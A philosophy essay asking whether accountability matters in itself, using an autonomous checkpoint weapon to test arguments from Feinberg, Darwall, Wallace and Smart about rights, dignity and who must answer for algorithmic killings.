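# Does Accountability Matter in Itself? Dignity, Rights and Life-and-Death Decisions by Algorithm

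## The question and the argument in outline

Accountability is a relation in which one party has to answer to another for what it did, and may face blame, punishment or a demand to put things right. The word comes from bookkeeping. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces it to the England of William I, who in 1085 required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Today the word mostly refers to the reverse relation, in which the powerful answer to everyone else. Defenders of accountability usually point to its effects, arguing that people who expect to be questioned behave better and follow rules they might otherwise ignore. A further claim is that accountability also matters in itself, because persons hold rights and may demand an answer from anyone who violates them. If that is true, it bears on whether algorithms should decide who lives and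 who dies, since an algorithm can kill a person but cannot answer to anyone for it.

Suppose a farmer drives towards a military checkpoint at dusk with a load of irrigation pipe. A soldier mistakes the pipe for rocket tubes. He has orders to fire a warning shot and has time to look through his scope again, but he does neither and kills the farmer. Now suppose the checkpoint is guarded by an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its software classifies the pipe as rockets, and the weapon fires. The engineers had tested it carefully, the commander had followed sound rules in deploying it, and nobody could have foreseen the error.

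Suppose the two arrangements are otherwise equal. The same number of people die at such checkpoints over a year, the threat of a court martial prevents exactly as many bad shootings as the engineers' testing, and the army pays the farmer's widow the same sum. The remaining difference is that she can ask a soldier why he did not look again, reject his excuse, and resent or forgive him, but has nobody to ask if the weapon killed her husband. Has the weapon's victim, or his widow, lost anything as a result?

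Many people will feel that something is missing, but the feeling is weak evidence. A checkpoint killing for which nobody is at fault is hard to believe in, and readers may assume without noticing that an engineer was careless. The weapon's victim is also spared an insult that the soldier's victim suffered, since the soldier could not be bothered to look twice at the man he was about to kill. Perhaps the weapon's victim has lost a remedy for an insult he never received.

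### What accountability consists of

Bovens defines accountability as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify his conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament or a single person. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the process into much the same steps and calls the explaining part answerability. The consequences need not be formal. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anybody but still get people redress.

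Bovens was writing about the European Union, where the forum may well be an audit office. A soldier who answers to his own army's court fits his definition even if the farmer's widow never hears about it. An argument from rights also requires the forum to include the person wronged, or someone who speaks for that person. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, compares the two arrangements to criminal law, where the public's representatives decide whether to prosecute, and civil law, where only the injured party decides whether to sue.

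In ordinary speech, people confuse accountability with several related ideas. One is causing harm, but a falling rock can kill people without being accountable for their deaths. Another is owing compensation, but an insurer pays for a crash in which it had no part. Accountability also differs from an engineer's duty to test a weapon before anyone uses it, because it concerns what somebody has already done, though the prospect of questions later can make people careful now. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) separates accountability, which needs a human being who must answer, from traceability, the ability to reconstruct from logs and data how a system reached an output. The widow in the weapon case could have the money, the complete logs and the word of engineers who did their duty, and still have no one who answers to her.

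### Rights, dignity and standing

The rights that matter for the argument are claims, in the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's sense of the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The farmer's right not to be killed is a claim against everyone, including the people at the checkpoint. The duty is directed because it is owed to A. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, gives the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. Breaking the promise is wrong and also wrongs Stephanie, whereas cutting down a redwood for fun may be wrong without wronging anyone.

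Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, tried to show what directed duties add by imagining Nowheresville, a place without them. Its people are kind, probably kinder than real people. They have duties, but they owe them to the law, to God or to a sovereign, never to one another. When two motorists collide there, neither is accountable to the other or has grounds for complaint, whoever was at fault. Nowheresville punishes disobedience, so it need not lack deterrence. But its people lack standing, the authority to make a demand or complaint that another person has to take into account.

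The weapon's checkpoint resembles Feinberg's Nowheresville on a small scale, but the comparison is limited. Feinberg took away every right at once, so the unease his story produces could come from the loss of any of them. The farmer at the checkpoint still has a right to life, but there is no one to answer for his death.

Dignity is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* identifies four broad meanings in use: composure, integrity, high rank, and the unearned worth or status that all humans share equally. The argument concerns only the last, and in particular the idea that dignity is connected to the authority to make claims on others. Feinberg suggested in passing that human dignity may just be the recognizable capacity to assert claims, and Darwall develops a similar idea at length. On this understanding, dignity is the equal standing of persons who hold rights.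 This definition ties dignity so closely to accountability that anyone who argues from one to the other has to take care not to build the conclusion into the definition.

### Being able to ask, and asking

A person who has a right need not use it. In Feinberg's example, Nip has a claim against Tuck and can press it, complain if Tuck ignores it, or release Tuck from it. Darwall likewise holds that after a wrong, only the victim can decide whether to forgive. So the argument cannot be that every wrong must end in a hearing. The widow of the soldier's victim keeps her full standing even if she never wants to hear the soldier's name and stays at home. The widow in the weapon case is in a different position, because she could not ask for a hearing even if she wanted one. Bovens similarly holds that, for institutions, the possibility of sanctions distinguishes accountability from merely handing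 over information, whether or not anyone imposes them.

But "possibility" could mean that the widow can in practice put her question to somebody, or that somebody owes her an answer. A sniper who killed her husband and was never identified would still owe her an answer, whereas in the weapon case, by stipulation, nobody does. If the first meaning matters, an unsolved murder deprives her of as much as the weapon does, and the complaint against algorithms is an ordinary complaint about failures of justice. The argument about delegation is most distinctive when it relies on the second meaning, because the weapon case is then worse in a way that better policing could not repair.

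The farmer is dead in both versions, so he cannot ask for an answer. If the possibility of an answer matters to him and not only to his widow, it must have mattered while he was still driving up the road. He was then subject to a power that could kill him by mistake without anyone owing an answer for it. Feinberg describes subjects in a comparable position. Their sovereign can harm them as he likes, and they have no valid grievance against him because any duty he has to treat them well is a duty to God.

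### The five premises

A delegated decision is one an algorithm makes without a person judging the particular case. The argument against delegating some decisions runs as follows.

1. Holding a right includes standing to demand an answer from whoever violates it.
2. That standing is part of a person's dignity, so keeping it usable matters apart from its effects.
3. When an algorithm decides, sometimes nobody can fittingly answer for the result.
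4. Delegation then removes something that others owe to persons, which is a reason against it.
5. Where life is at stake, that reason is strong enough to limit delegation.

Premises 1 and 2 are about persons, and their truth does not depend on whether computers exist. Someone could accept both but think that premise 3 describes nothing real. Someone could also accept everything up to premise 4 but find the resulting reason too weak to change any policy.

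Premise 1 needs a right to give its holder some authority that bystanders lack. Darwall argues that it does. Jonker doubts that this authority lies in making demands, because third parties may make them too, and it is good when they do so for a victim who is too timid or unaware to object. For Jonker, the wronged person is special as the one who should receive the apology and redress, and who can accept them and forgive. A defender of premise 1 can accept most of this, since premise 1 is only that a right *includes* standing to demand an answer. But the loss in the weapon case would then look more like a missing apology than a missing explanation. Infants and comatose adults are a harder problem. They can't demand anything, yet hardly anyone doubts that they have rights, such as a right against torture. Unless someone else can hold the standing for them, the protection that the argument offers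 the farmer would not extend to his baby daughter on his lap.

The weak point of premise 2 is the word "so". Even if standing is part of dignity, it may not follow that the standing must be usable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on dignity reports the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between having a status and having others recognise it. A man can be legally free while somebody keeps him in chains. By the same reasoning, the farmer keeps his full standing even if no one ever answers for his death. *Dignity and Rights* (Zylberman, 2025) offers one reply, comparing dignity and rights to dispositions like solubility. Sugar is soluble before anybody drops it in water, but the disposition is only realised when it dissolves. In Zylberman's view, dignity likewise exists before others recognise it and becomes fully actual through their recognition. A standing that nobody can respond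 to would then be defective in itself. Zylberman presents this as the sketch of a model and does not claim to have established it.

Premise 2 also faces a rival explanation from rule consequentialists, who judge rules by the results of having them. They can approve of the whole practice of complaint, apology and forgiveness, and attribute its value to the good it does. Darwall thinks that such views cannot account for obligation, but *Morality, Accountability and the Wrong Kind of Reasons* (2015) replies that Darwall's reasoning confuses being right to set up a practice with having a right to set it up. If the reply works, Darwall's argument does not rule out the rule consequentialist explanation, and premise 2 needs separate support from cases where the practice no longer has good effects but still seems valuable.

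Premise 3 depends heavily on the word "fittingly". A legislature can always name somebody, such as the commander, and make him pay or even send him to prison. But the premise requires that sometimes no person's own conduct warrants the demand, because nobody involved had enough knowledge or control. Philosophers dispute whether such responsibility gaps exist. Heyns (2017), writing on autonomous weapons, says that it is not clear who is responsible when robots get it wrong. That claim is weaker than premise 3, because it may be unclear who should answer even when someone should.

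The argument seems most likely to fail at premise 4. A right corresponds to a duty, and a machine, like a falling rock, has no duties. If the engineers and the commander breached no duty either, then nobody violated the farmer's right. Premise 1 entitles him to an answer from whoever violates his right, so in that case it entitles him to nothing, and delegation has taken nothing from him. The more completely premise 3 is true, the less premise 1 seems to entitle him to. The solution is to place the breach earlier, when people give a machine the power to kill. They may owe everyone it endangers an arrangement under which somebody will answer for each death, and they wrong those people by failing to provide one.

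That repair creates a difficulty for the argument, because it reintroduces a person who can answer. Whoever chose to delegate can answer for that choice, though not for the moment when the weapon mistook pipe for rockets, and this may or may not satisfy the widow. Premise 4 must also account for consent. Right-holders can release others from many duties, so a patient who knowingly agrees to let an algorithm decide has perhaps given up an answer, while the farmer, whom nobody consulted, was deprived of one.

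Premise 5 concerns how much weight accountability has, which the other four premises don't address. Heyns holds that the right to life itself requires accountability. If so, killing without it violates the most serious right there is. But the people whom a more accurate weapon would spare hold the same right, and they stand to lose their lives, while others stand to lose accountability for a killing. Premise 5 therefore holds only if accountability justifies at least some additional deaths, or if the limit applies only where keeping a human decision leads to few or no additional deaths. The word "limit" allows measures well short of a ban, such as a rule that no weapon may fire until a named officer has judged the particular target.

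## How to tell value in itself from useful effects

According to Premise 2, people's ability to use their standing to demand an answer matters apart from any effects. But accountability has so many good effects that they might explain all the value people see in it.

### What accountability is good for

On the instrumental view, the only reason to hold anyone accountable is that doing so has useful effects. A soldier who expects questions about a shooting has a reason to look through his scope again. He may learn something from explaining himself afterwards, and so may the recruits who hear about it. A hearing can also bring out facts that his superiors lacked, for instance that the evening shift stopped firing warning shots months ago. Farmers who know that the army looks into its mistakes have more reason to trust it and to report what they see on the road.

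The philosopher J. J. C. Smart took this view to its conclusion. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by the happiness they produce. In *Utilitarianism for and against*, Smart (1973) distinguished the usefulness of an action from the usefulness of praising or blaming it. In his example, a sailor fighting a just war should praise the enemy submarine commander he has captured, although the commander's skill did only harm, because the praise will spur the sailor's own men to similar skill. Smart also discussed the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. He thought it nonsense to ask who bears *the* responsibility for such a defeat, and proposed asking instead, "Whom would it be useful to blame?" Heavy blame might make the blacksmith neurotic, so that he shoes even more horses badly, but blaming a general who loses a battle because he is drunk is clearly useful.

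*Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (Jefferson 2018) quotes a 1961 article in which Smart applies the same idea to two boys who neglect their homework, one lazy and one stupid. Threats and promises can influence the lazy boy but make no difference to the stupid one, so it makes sense to hold only the lazy boy responsible. The idea also explains why we excuse people who act under compulsion or through insanity or innocent ignorance, since blaming them generally does little to regulate behaviour. The theory therefore explains whom to hold to account as well as why to do so.

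Smart's theory, however, makes it hard to tell blame from animal training, as Jefferson concedes. A dog that steals a chop also responds to scolding. The theory also fits badly with blame that comes too late to improve anybody. A French court convicted Klaus Barbie, the former Gestapo chief in Lyon, more than forty years after his crimes, and few of the people who wanted the conviction probably hoped to reform him.

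Vargas (2013), in *Building Better Beings*, offers a version that handles both cases better. For Vargas, praise and blame are worth having because they cultivate agents who recognise moral considerations and act on them, which dogs cannot do. People may at first follow a norm to avoid blame, but many internalise it and follow it even when nobody is looking. Vargas seeks to justify the whole practice over time, so a particular act of blame can be appropriate even if it changes no one. Jefferson defends a similar theory and adds that blame may work better when the person blaming is not trying to educate. On this theory, the widow can resent the soldier wholeheartedly without thinking about improving him. The instrumental view is therefore compatible with the fact that wronged people rarely think about effects.

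A drawback of this view, however, is that it makes accountability replaceable. If a harmless pill gave soldiers the same moral sensitivity as years of answering for their conduct, and the army could learn what it needed from cameras, an instrumentalist would have little reason to keep the hearings. At the automated checkpoint, the engineers' testing has already replaced deterrence. Anyone who thinks the widow has still lost something must explain what kind of value the lost thing had.

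### Final value that depends on a wrong

"Value in itself" can mean final value or intrinsic value, and Korsgaard (1983) argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* that philosophers often confuse the two. One distinction concerns how people value a thing, which has final value if it is worth having for its own sake and instrumental value if it is worth having for the sake of something else. The other concerns the source of the value, which is intrinsic if it lies in the thing itself and extrinsic if it comes from elsewhere. People who contrast "intrinsic" with "instrumental" mix the two distinctions, and may conclude that anything whose value depends on something else is valuable only as a means.

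*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) uses a dress that Princess Diana wore as a counterexample. A collector can treasure the dress for its own sake, with no plan to wear or sell it, even though an identical dress from the same shop would mean nothing to him. The dress then has final value, but it gets that value from its history. Some philosophers find such examples unconvincing and think intrinsic value is still the basic notion.

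If accountability has final value, it has it in the way the dress does. Calling someone to account could have final value only if he did wrong, since there is nothing good in making an innocent man answer for a crime. Even then, a killing followed by an honest hearing is not better than no killing, and nobody should commit a wrong so that somebody can answer for it. Similarly, it may be good for its own sake that a man mourns his wife, although it would have been far better if she had lived.

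The *ability* to call people to account requires only that people could wrong one another, which was already true while the farmer was driving towards the checkpoint. A defender of premise 2 can therefore say that the farmer had something of value before anyone fired, without claiming that it would be better to have more wrongs and more hearings.

### Making the world better, and paying a debt

Even if accountability has final value, that is not enough for the argument about delegation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) defines retributivism partly by the claim that imposing deserved punishment is "morally right or intrinsically good", whatever further goods may come of it. Being morally right and being intrinsically good are quite different, and the two are easy to confuse with accountability as well.

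Suppose the army has one investigator, who has time either for a long hearing about the farmer's death or for two shorter hearings about other deaths. If accountability just makes the world better, then two hearings are presumably better than one, and the farmer's widow has no grounds for complaint. If the army owes each widow a hearing, it may still choose the two shorter ones, but she can complain that it has failed in its duty to her. The two ideas also have different implications if she decides she doesn't want a hearing. She can release the army from its duty to her, but she can't stop a hearing from making the world better just by saying she doesn't want it.

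In a later essay of the same title, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2005) point out that it can be fitting to respect, protect or cherish something valuable, and not only to produce more of it. This suits premise 2, which connects accountability with dignity, since answering the widow may be a way of respecting her rather than of adding something good to the world. But a visitor can respect a cathedral without owing it anything, and premise 4 says that delegation removes something that others owe to persons. So even a convincing proof that accountability has final value would not show that it is owed to anyone.

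### Taking the effects away

The usual way to look for final value is to imagine a thing without its effects and ask whether anything worth having remains. The most famous case comes from Immanuel Kant's *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). The people of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Kant says they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, so that he gets what his deeds deserve and they do not become accomplices in the injustice. The execution cannot protect the society, which will no longer exist.

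Kant's case fits accountability poorly. Executing a man ends his ability to answer to anyone. Kant's reasons also concern the murderer's desert and the islanders' own guilt, and he doesn't mention the victim's family. Someone could accept all of Kant's reasons and still think the family has no claim to anything.

A private case would be closer. Suppose the soldier who shot the farmer is now old and dying, alone in a remote clinic. He will never hurt anyone again, and nobody else will ever hear what happens in the room. The farmer's widow has found him, and she asks why he did not look a second time. It seems better for him to answer than to stay silent. But an answer might relieve her or tell her something she didn't know, and those are effects too. So suppose that she already knows everything he could tell her, and that she will be exactly as unhappy whether he speaks or not. The judgement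 that he should answer is now much less firm. Some people will still hold it, simply because he killed her husband and she is asking, and premise 2 depends on that remaining conviction.

Retributivists have long argued this way about punishment. Hanna describes their standard strategy as presenting a notorious Nazi and relying on the intuition that he deserves to suffer. Berman discusses an objection by the legal philosopher Victor Tadros that such thought experiments support retributivism less than its defenders assume. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the intuition should carry weight only if retributivists can connect it with deeper moral principles. The same caution applies to the clinic.

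It is hard to remove every useful effect from a thought experiment. If Kant's islanders spare the murderer, he presumably sails away with everyone else, and a reader may be worrying about his next neighbours. The comparison between the two checkpoints has the same problem. It kept the deaths, the deterrence and the payment to the widow equal, but left out what happens to the soldiers. If Vargas is right, people who have to answer for what they do become more responsive to moral reasons, and an army that hands its shooting decisions to machines loses some of that training. Part of what readers find missing at the automated checkpoint may therefore be this useful effect on soldiers.

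Even a story that perfectly excluded the useful effects of accountability would not remove the influence of the reader's upbringing. Smart remarks that people come to like praise for its own sake, though it works as a means of influencing them. He also warns that a case's likeness to quite different ones may distort moral feelings about it. Vargas's theory raises the same suspicion, because a person who has properly internalised the norms of accountability will want the dying soldier to answer whether or not it does any good. We would expect this reaction whether accountability matters in itself or only for its effects, so it does little to decide between the two views.

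This second objection is weaker than it looks, because a feeling can arise because it is useful and still be correct. Concern for other people's happiness probably arose that way too, and Smart doesn't distrust it for that reason. He replies that generalised benevolence is simple and natural, and so is better grounded than particular moral feelings. But someone who doubts that happiness is all that matters has little reason to give benevolence this special status.

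The test can also miss a value. If a reader concludes that the old soldier's answer is worthless once it can make no difference to the widow, the effects may have been all that mattered, or the answer may have final value only between people who can still respond to it, for example by believing it or forgiving because of it. The English philosopher G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. If accountability is valuable only as part of such a whole, removing its effects also removes the value the test was meant to find. Korsgaard's distinction allows for this, since an effect can be a condition of a thing's value without being the purpose the thing serves.

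A more modest comparison, which keeps the effects the same and changes who is asking, works better than removing all the effects. Suppose a curious stranger comes to the clinic and asks the widow's question, and an answer would do the stranger as much good as the widow. If the soldier still seems to have more reason to answer the widow, the amount of good done cannot explain the difference. That is some evidence that the soldier owes an answer to her in particular, though training could also explain this reaction. Experiments on people's motives for punishing use similar comparisons, but they can only show what motivates people, which may not be a good reason.

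### Whether usefulness is the wrong sort of reason

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962), a lecture on free will, suggests an objection to the instrumental view that does not depend on removing effects. In the lecture, an optimist defends blame and punishment on the grounds that they regulate behaviour in socially desirable ways. A pessimist replies that this is "not even the right sort of basis" for these practices as people understand them.

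A bribe shows what "the right sort" means. If a rich man offers me a fortune to believe that the earth is flat, he gives me a reason to want the belief but no evidence for it. Similarly, it might be useful for the widow to resent the soldier, but that would not show that he did anything to resent. Resentment responds to the attitude behind an action. Strawson notes that if someone treads on his hand by accident while trying to help him, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but the contempt will make him feel a kind of resentment that the accident will not.

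Darwall turned this remark into an argument against consequentialism, the family of theories that base morality on good outcomes. As Miller (2014) explains in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, the argument starts from the claim that holding someone responsible presupposes the authority to make demands of him. The good that such authority would do is a reason to want it, but not a reason to believe that one has it. Darwall then extends the argument from blame to wrongness, drawing on John Stuart Mill's view that calling an act wrong implies that the agent ought to be punished in some way, if only by his own conscience. If so, the usefulness of forbidding an act cannot by itself show that the act is wrong. Darwall thinks that a consequentialist who defends whole practices instead of single acts only postpones this problem.

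Strawson supports Darwall's view less than Darwall supposes. Miller points out that the famous sentence expresses the pessimist's view, and that Strawson did not fully agree with either side. At the end of the lecture, Strawson says the optimist's position is right if it is radically modified to take account of attitudes like resentment. He adds that it is "far from wrong" to stress how well these practices regulate behaviour, and that people may have good reason to change a practice if it turns out not to work. He exempts the framework of human attitudes as a whole from this kind of assessment, writing that it "neither calls for, nor permits" a rational justification from outside (quoted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*).

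That does little to support premise 2. If the framework as a whole needs no justification, it does not need final value to justify it. And handing checkpoint decisions to a machine would change one practice without abolishing resentment and forgiveness among human beings. Strawson allows people to revise particular practices based on how well they work.

Darwall's argument can stand without Strawson's authority, but Micah Lott argues in *Morality, Accountability and the Wrong Kind of Reasons* that it fails against indirect consequentialism. *Non-Consequentialism Demystified* (Nye, Plunkett and Ku 2015) explains that theories of this kind, which include rule consequentialism, judge an act by how good the outcomes of something other than the act are. Lott distinguishes being right to set up a practice from having a right to set it up. Suppose a village gives its miller authority over the sluice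 gates because this prevents floods. The villagers can be right to do so simply because floods are bad. When the miller later orders a neighbour to close a gate, he relies on his authority and need not mention floods. Lott also tries two ways of strengthening Darwall's argument and finds neither convincing.

Miller reaches a similar position with a different argument. People can sometimes step back from their resentments and ask, as a matter of policy, what they should train themselves and their children to resent. The answer may depend entirely on consequences. Because it does not yet settle who has authority over whom, it needs no premise about authority and does not break Darwall's rule. When they return to ordinary life, the same people blame and demand answers for the usual reasons.

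Lott and Miller seem right that Darwall has not refuted the indirect view. His argument does count against Smart, who wanted to replace the question of who is responsible with the question of whom it would be useful to blame. The widow is asking who is responsible, and an answer to Smart's question would not satisfy her. But Vargas or Miller can let her ask who is responsible, and can agree that the soldier's usefulness as an example is not part of her complaint.

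On the indirect view, nothing guarantees that the widow's authority would outlast its usefulness. Miller's argument shows at most why people have reason to become the sort who believe that a widow may demand an answer. If engineers could secure the same benefits without anyone answering to her, the reason for keeping up that belief would lapse, at least at checkpoints, and on the indirect view she would have nothing to complain of. Darwall would say that she still had a claim. Neither the charge that usefulness is the wrong sort of reason nor the dying soldier's case settles that disagreement. To settle it, a defender of premise 2 has to show that the widow's authority comes from something other than the good it does. Darwall's own theory attempts this by deriving her authority from the equal standing of persons.

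## Why having a right includes standing to demand an answer

Darwall builds on Feinberg's idea that a right is something its holder can claim. If they are correct, the farmer's right to life includes the authority to question the soldier, whether or not the questions do any good.

### What is missing from Nowheresville

Feinberg builds Nowheresville, his imagined place without rights, in stages. He starts with kindness and then adds duties, because Kant thought that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. One person's duty often implies another person's right, so to keep rights out, Feinberg adds only duties that are not owed to anyone. The word "duty" once meant something due to somebody, as a payment is due to a creditor, but it now covers anything a person must do for whatever reason. For example, a driver must stop at a red light, though nobody in particular can claim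 the stop as his due.

Feinberg next adds desert. A master may think it fitting to reward a servant for unusually good work, but the servant has no complaint if the reward never comes. Teachers in Nowheresville try to give students the grades they deserve, but when a teacher gets a grade wrong, the student doesn't feel aggrieved. Finally, Feinberg adds promises, property and marriage, but people owe the obligations these create to God or a ruler rather than to each other. He compares this with religious tracts which teach that "it takes three to marry", so that an unfaithful husband wrongs God and not his wife. Small children often think the same way. A boy who has kicked his brother may gladly apologise to his father but balk at apologising to his brother, because that would mean admitting that his brother is someone he can wrong.

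Nowheresville now has kindness, law, fair grades and working contracts, but nobody in it ever claims anything. Feinberg distinguishes two kinds of claiming. Anyone can claim *that* an umbrella is Smith's, but only Smith or his representative can *make claim to* the umbrella. Similarly, a passer-by at the checkpoint can say that the soldier wronged the farmer, but only the farmer or someone speaking for him can press the complaint as something due.

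Feinberg thinks that claiming gives rights their special moral importance. People who can make claims can "look others in the eye" and feel that they are, in some basic way, anyone's equal. A person without rights can be grateful for good treatment and hurt by bad treatment, but he can't regard good treatment as his due. This is why Feinberg connects claiming with both self-respect and dignity.

In class notes on Feinberg's essay, a teacher at Pomona College asks why criticism would not support self-respect as well as claiming does. People in Nowheresville can still tell a neighbour that he behaves badly, and neither criticising him nor making a claim against him will by itself keep his rubbish out of their yard. The teacher also finds the loss of self-respect easier to understand if the people of Nowheresville think that others have rights and they do not. This is a fair worry, because in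 the final version of Feinberg's example God or the ruler holds every right. Some of what seems degrading about Nowheresville may be this inequality rather than the absence of claiming.

A better reply to the point about criticism is that a neighbour can agree he has behaved badly and still think he owes his critic nothing.

### A demand and a reason to relieve pain

Suppose a man is standing on a woman's foot. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways she might give him a reason to move. She could get him to see that she is in pain and to want the pain to stop, perhaps just by grimacing. He would then see her pain as a bad state of the world that anyone able to end it has reason to end, and he happens to be well placed to do so. Or she could demand that he get off. The demand gives him a reason that applies to him in particular, as the person standing on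 her foot, and he can accept that reason only if he accepts her authority to make the demand. Darwall calls it a second-personal reason because it depends on one person's authority to address another as "you".

The two reasons also differ in what follows if he stays where he is. If she only pointed out her pain, he has failed to improve a bad situation. If she had the authority to demand that he move, she also has grounds for complaint.

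Premise 1 depends on this last step. The farmer's right is first a claim that people not shoot him, and the authority to demand that seems different from the authority to demand an explanation afterwards. Gilbert, in *Rights and Demands*, treats a duty to someone as equivalent to that person's standing to demand the action, and distinguishes this from complaining and blaming. Darwall thinks the two kinds of authority are inseparable. If the man accepts that the woman can demand that he move, he must also accept that she may complain or otherwise hold him accountable if he doesn't. If he could ignore her demand without giving her grounds to do so, it would be only a request. Darwall adds that resentment and blame come with "an implicit RSVP", meaning that they call for a response from the person they address. So once somebody has violated the right, the authority to demand conduct becomes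 an authority to demand an answer.

Darwall also imagines a man who takes great care not to step on other people's feet. This man may treat the rule against doing so as outweighing everything else, but he denies that he is accountable to anyone, even God, for following it. In Darwall's view, such a man cannot consistently believe that anybody has a *right* that he keep off, and he respects the rule but not the people whose feet he avoids. Similarly, someone who contradicts himself breaks a requirement of reason, but strangers ordinarily have no standing to demand that he stop. The scrupulous man is better evidence for premise 1 than Nowheresville is, because Feinberg took away many things at once, whereas this man's neighbours are safe from being stepped on and lack only his accountability to them.

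Darwall defines four ideas in terms of one another. Applied to the woman and the man, they are roughly these:

- She has practical *authority* over him if and only if he has a second-personal reason to comply with her valid claims and is accountable to her for complying.
- He is *accountable* to her if and only if she has the authority to make some valid claim on him, which gives him a second-personal reason to comply.
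- A *valid claim* is one that she has the authority to make, and with which he therefore has a second-personal reason to comply.
- A *second-personal reason* is one that consists in, or derives from, such a claim.

Anyone who grants one of the four has to grant the others. Darwall also holds that no premise from outside the circle can entail any of them, so he thinks usefulness alone cannot establish authority.

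### From demands to dignity

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall argues that all persons, not only sergeants and creditors, have some authority to make demands. Schaab, in *Kant and the Second Person*, explains that the argument begins with the difference between holding someone accountable and goading him. If the woman points a gun at the man, she gets him to move by making it worse for him to stay, whereas if she makes a demand, she wants him to move because he recognises that she may require it. She therefore assumes that he can recognise this and can require it of himself. He can do that only from a point of view they share, which cannot depend on his being weaker or more frightened than she is. Darwall concludes that everyone who makes a demand presupposes that both parties share an authority simply as free and rational persons. He holds that dignity consists most fundamentally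 in this authority.

Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, gives an example of disregarding someone's autonomy. A middle-aged woman returns to her parents' house, and they press her to eat her broccoli. Even if they have considered how much she values making her own choices, and are right that she would still be better off eating it, they have failed to recognise her authority to decide for herself.

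The example is persuasive, but the general argument has a gap, because a person can recognise someone's authority as legitimate without sharing it. A private can recognise that his sergeant may order him to do push-ups, and can tell himself to do them, without having any authority over the sergeant. Darwall could reply that a sergeant's rank is legitimate only if it rests on principles that the private could accept as an equal, but this reply assumes the equality that the argument was supposed to establish.

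A review of *The Second-Person Standpoint* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises a different problem. Darwall allows that there could be a rational agent who acts only on the value of objects and states of affairs and never makes or acknowledges a demand. The reviewer asks why such an agent should count as missing something, when nobody thinks an oak deficient because it can't walk. This matters to Darwall because he wants to show that morality binds every rational agent. Premise 1 is less ambitious, since it concerns only what people are committed to if they already believe that persons have equal rights.

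### Wallace on directed duties

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace assumes moral equality rather than trying to derive it. In a 2019 interview about his book *The Moral Nexus* for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, he says that few people today can reject the assumption that nobody is morally more important than anyone else. Consequentialists take this to mean that everyone's interests count equally in a total, but Wallace thinks it means that each person's interests can be the basis of claims against others.

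Wallace's model is a promise, such as one to comment on a friend's manuscript. He thinks the same relation of duty and claim holds between strangers. We owe it to people on a crowded pavement not to block their way, though we have promised them nothing and may never have seen them before. The farmer's claim against the soldier likewise doesn't depend on any earlier dealings between them.

Wallace argues that this account explains two features of morality that consequentialism leaves obscure. The first is that breaking a promise is wrong even if it would lead other people to keep more of theirs, because the promisee has a claim against this promiser in particular. The second is that a person who flouts a moral requirement gives others a basis for blaming him, which a merely personal failing would not. Kumar (2020), in a review also titled *The Moral Nexus*, explains how claims ground complaints.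 The holder of a claim may expect others to respect it, may resent them if they don't, and is in a privileged position to forgive them. He is wronged when someone fails to give his claim its proper place in deciding what to do. On this view, the soldier wronged the farmer by not bothering to look again, and would have wronged him even if the shot had missed.

Wallace and Darwall disagree about whether a person's claim or the authority to demand its fulfilment comes first. *Rethinking Dignity* (Giselsson, 2018) reports Wallace's example of a victim too demoralised to object when someone steps on his gouty toe, in a community that sees nothing wrong with it. The duty to keep off the toe seems to exist even though nobody demands it. Darwall replies that there are two kinds of authority. The victim has an individual authority, which he can choose whether to use. Everyone, including the wrongdoer,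 also has a representative authority to hold people to what morality requires. Darwall's example is Robert Mugabe's abuse of dissidents in Zimbabwe. Only the dissidents can forgive Mugabe for it, but he could not genuinely accept their complaint without also blaming himself, and so making a demand of himself that anybody could make.

Darwall's later paper *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* adds the case of a man who has made two promises and can keep only one. Each promisee has a claim on him, but he also has to work out which promise is weightier, and that isn't a matter of what he owes to either of them. Darwall seems right that morality needs more than claims between pairs of people. But premise 1 requires only those claims, whether or not they rest on a wider authority.

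Kumar doubts the connection between claims and accountability. He agrees that affluent people who give nothing to relieve poverty act wrongly, and that the poor may hold them accountable, but he finds it implausible that they wrong the poor by not contributing. If he is right, people can be accountable even when they have disregarded nobody's claim. This weakens Wallace's case for basing all of morality on claims, which relies on our practice of holding people accountable. It doesn't affect premise 1, which says that rights bring accountability, not that accountability always requires a right. Nor does it help the widow in the weapon case, whose husband may have suffered no violation of his rights, because somebody in Kumar's examples has still acted wrongly, while the engineers and the commander at the automated checkpoint have not.

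### What a link between concepts can show

Even if having a right includes standing to demand an answer, that standing may not be worth having. Duelling, which the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions, is an example. Under a code of honour, by definition, a gentleman whose family is insulted has standing to demand satisfaction, and the man who insulted them is accountable to him. Yet a person who says "Ungentlemanly, so what?" makes no mistake, and few people today would want to revive duelling to restore that standing.

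Darwall accepts something similar about morality. He thinks a sceptic who doubts that moral obligations give anyone a real reason to act could still agree with his analysis of what obligations purport to be. He also says in 3:AM's interview *From the Second Person* that someone could accept his conceptual arguments and build a rule utilitarianism on the idea of equal authority.

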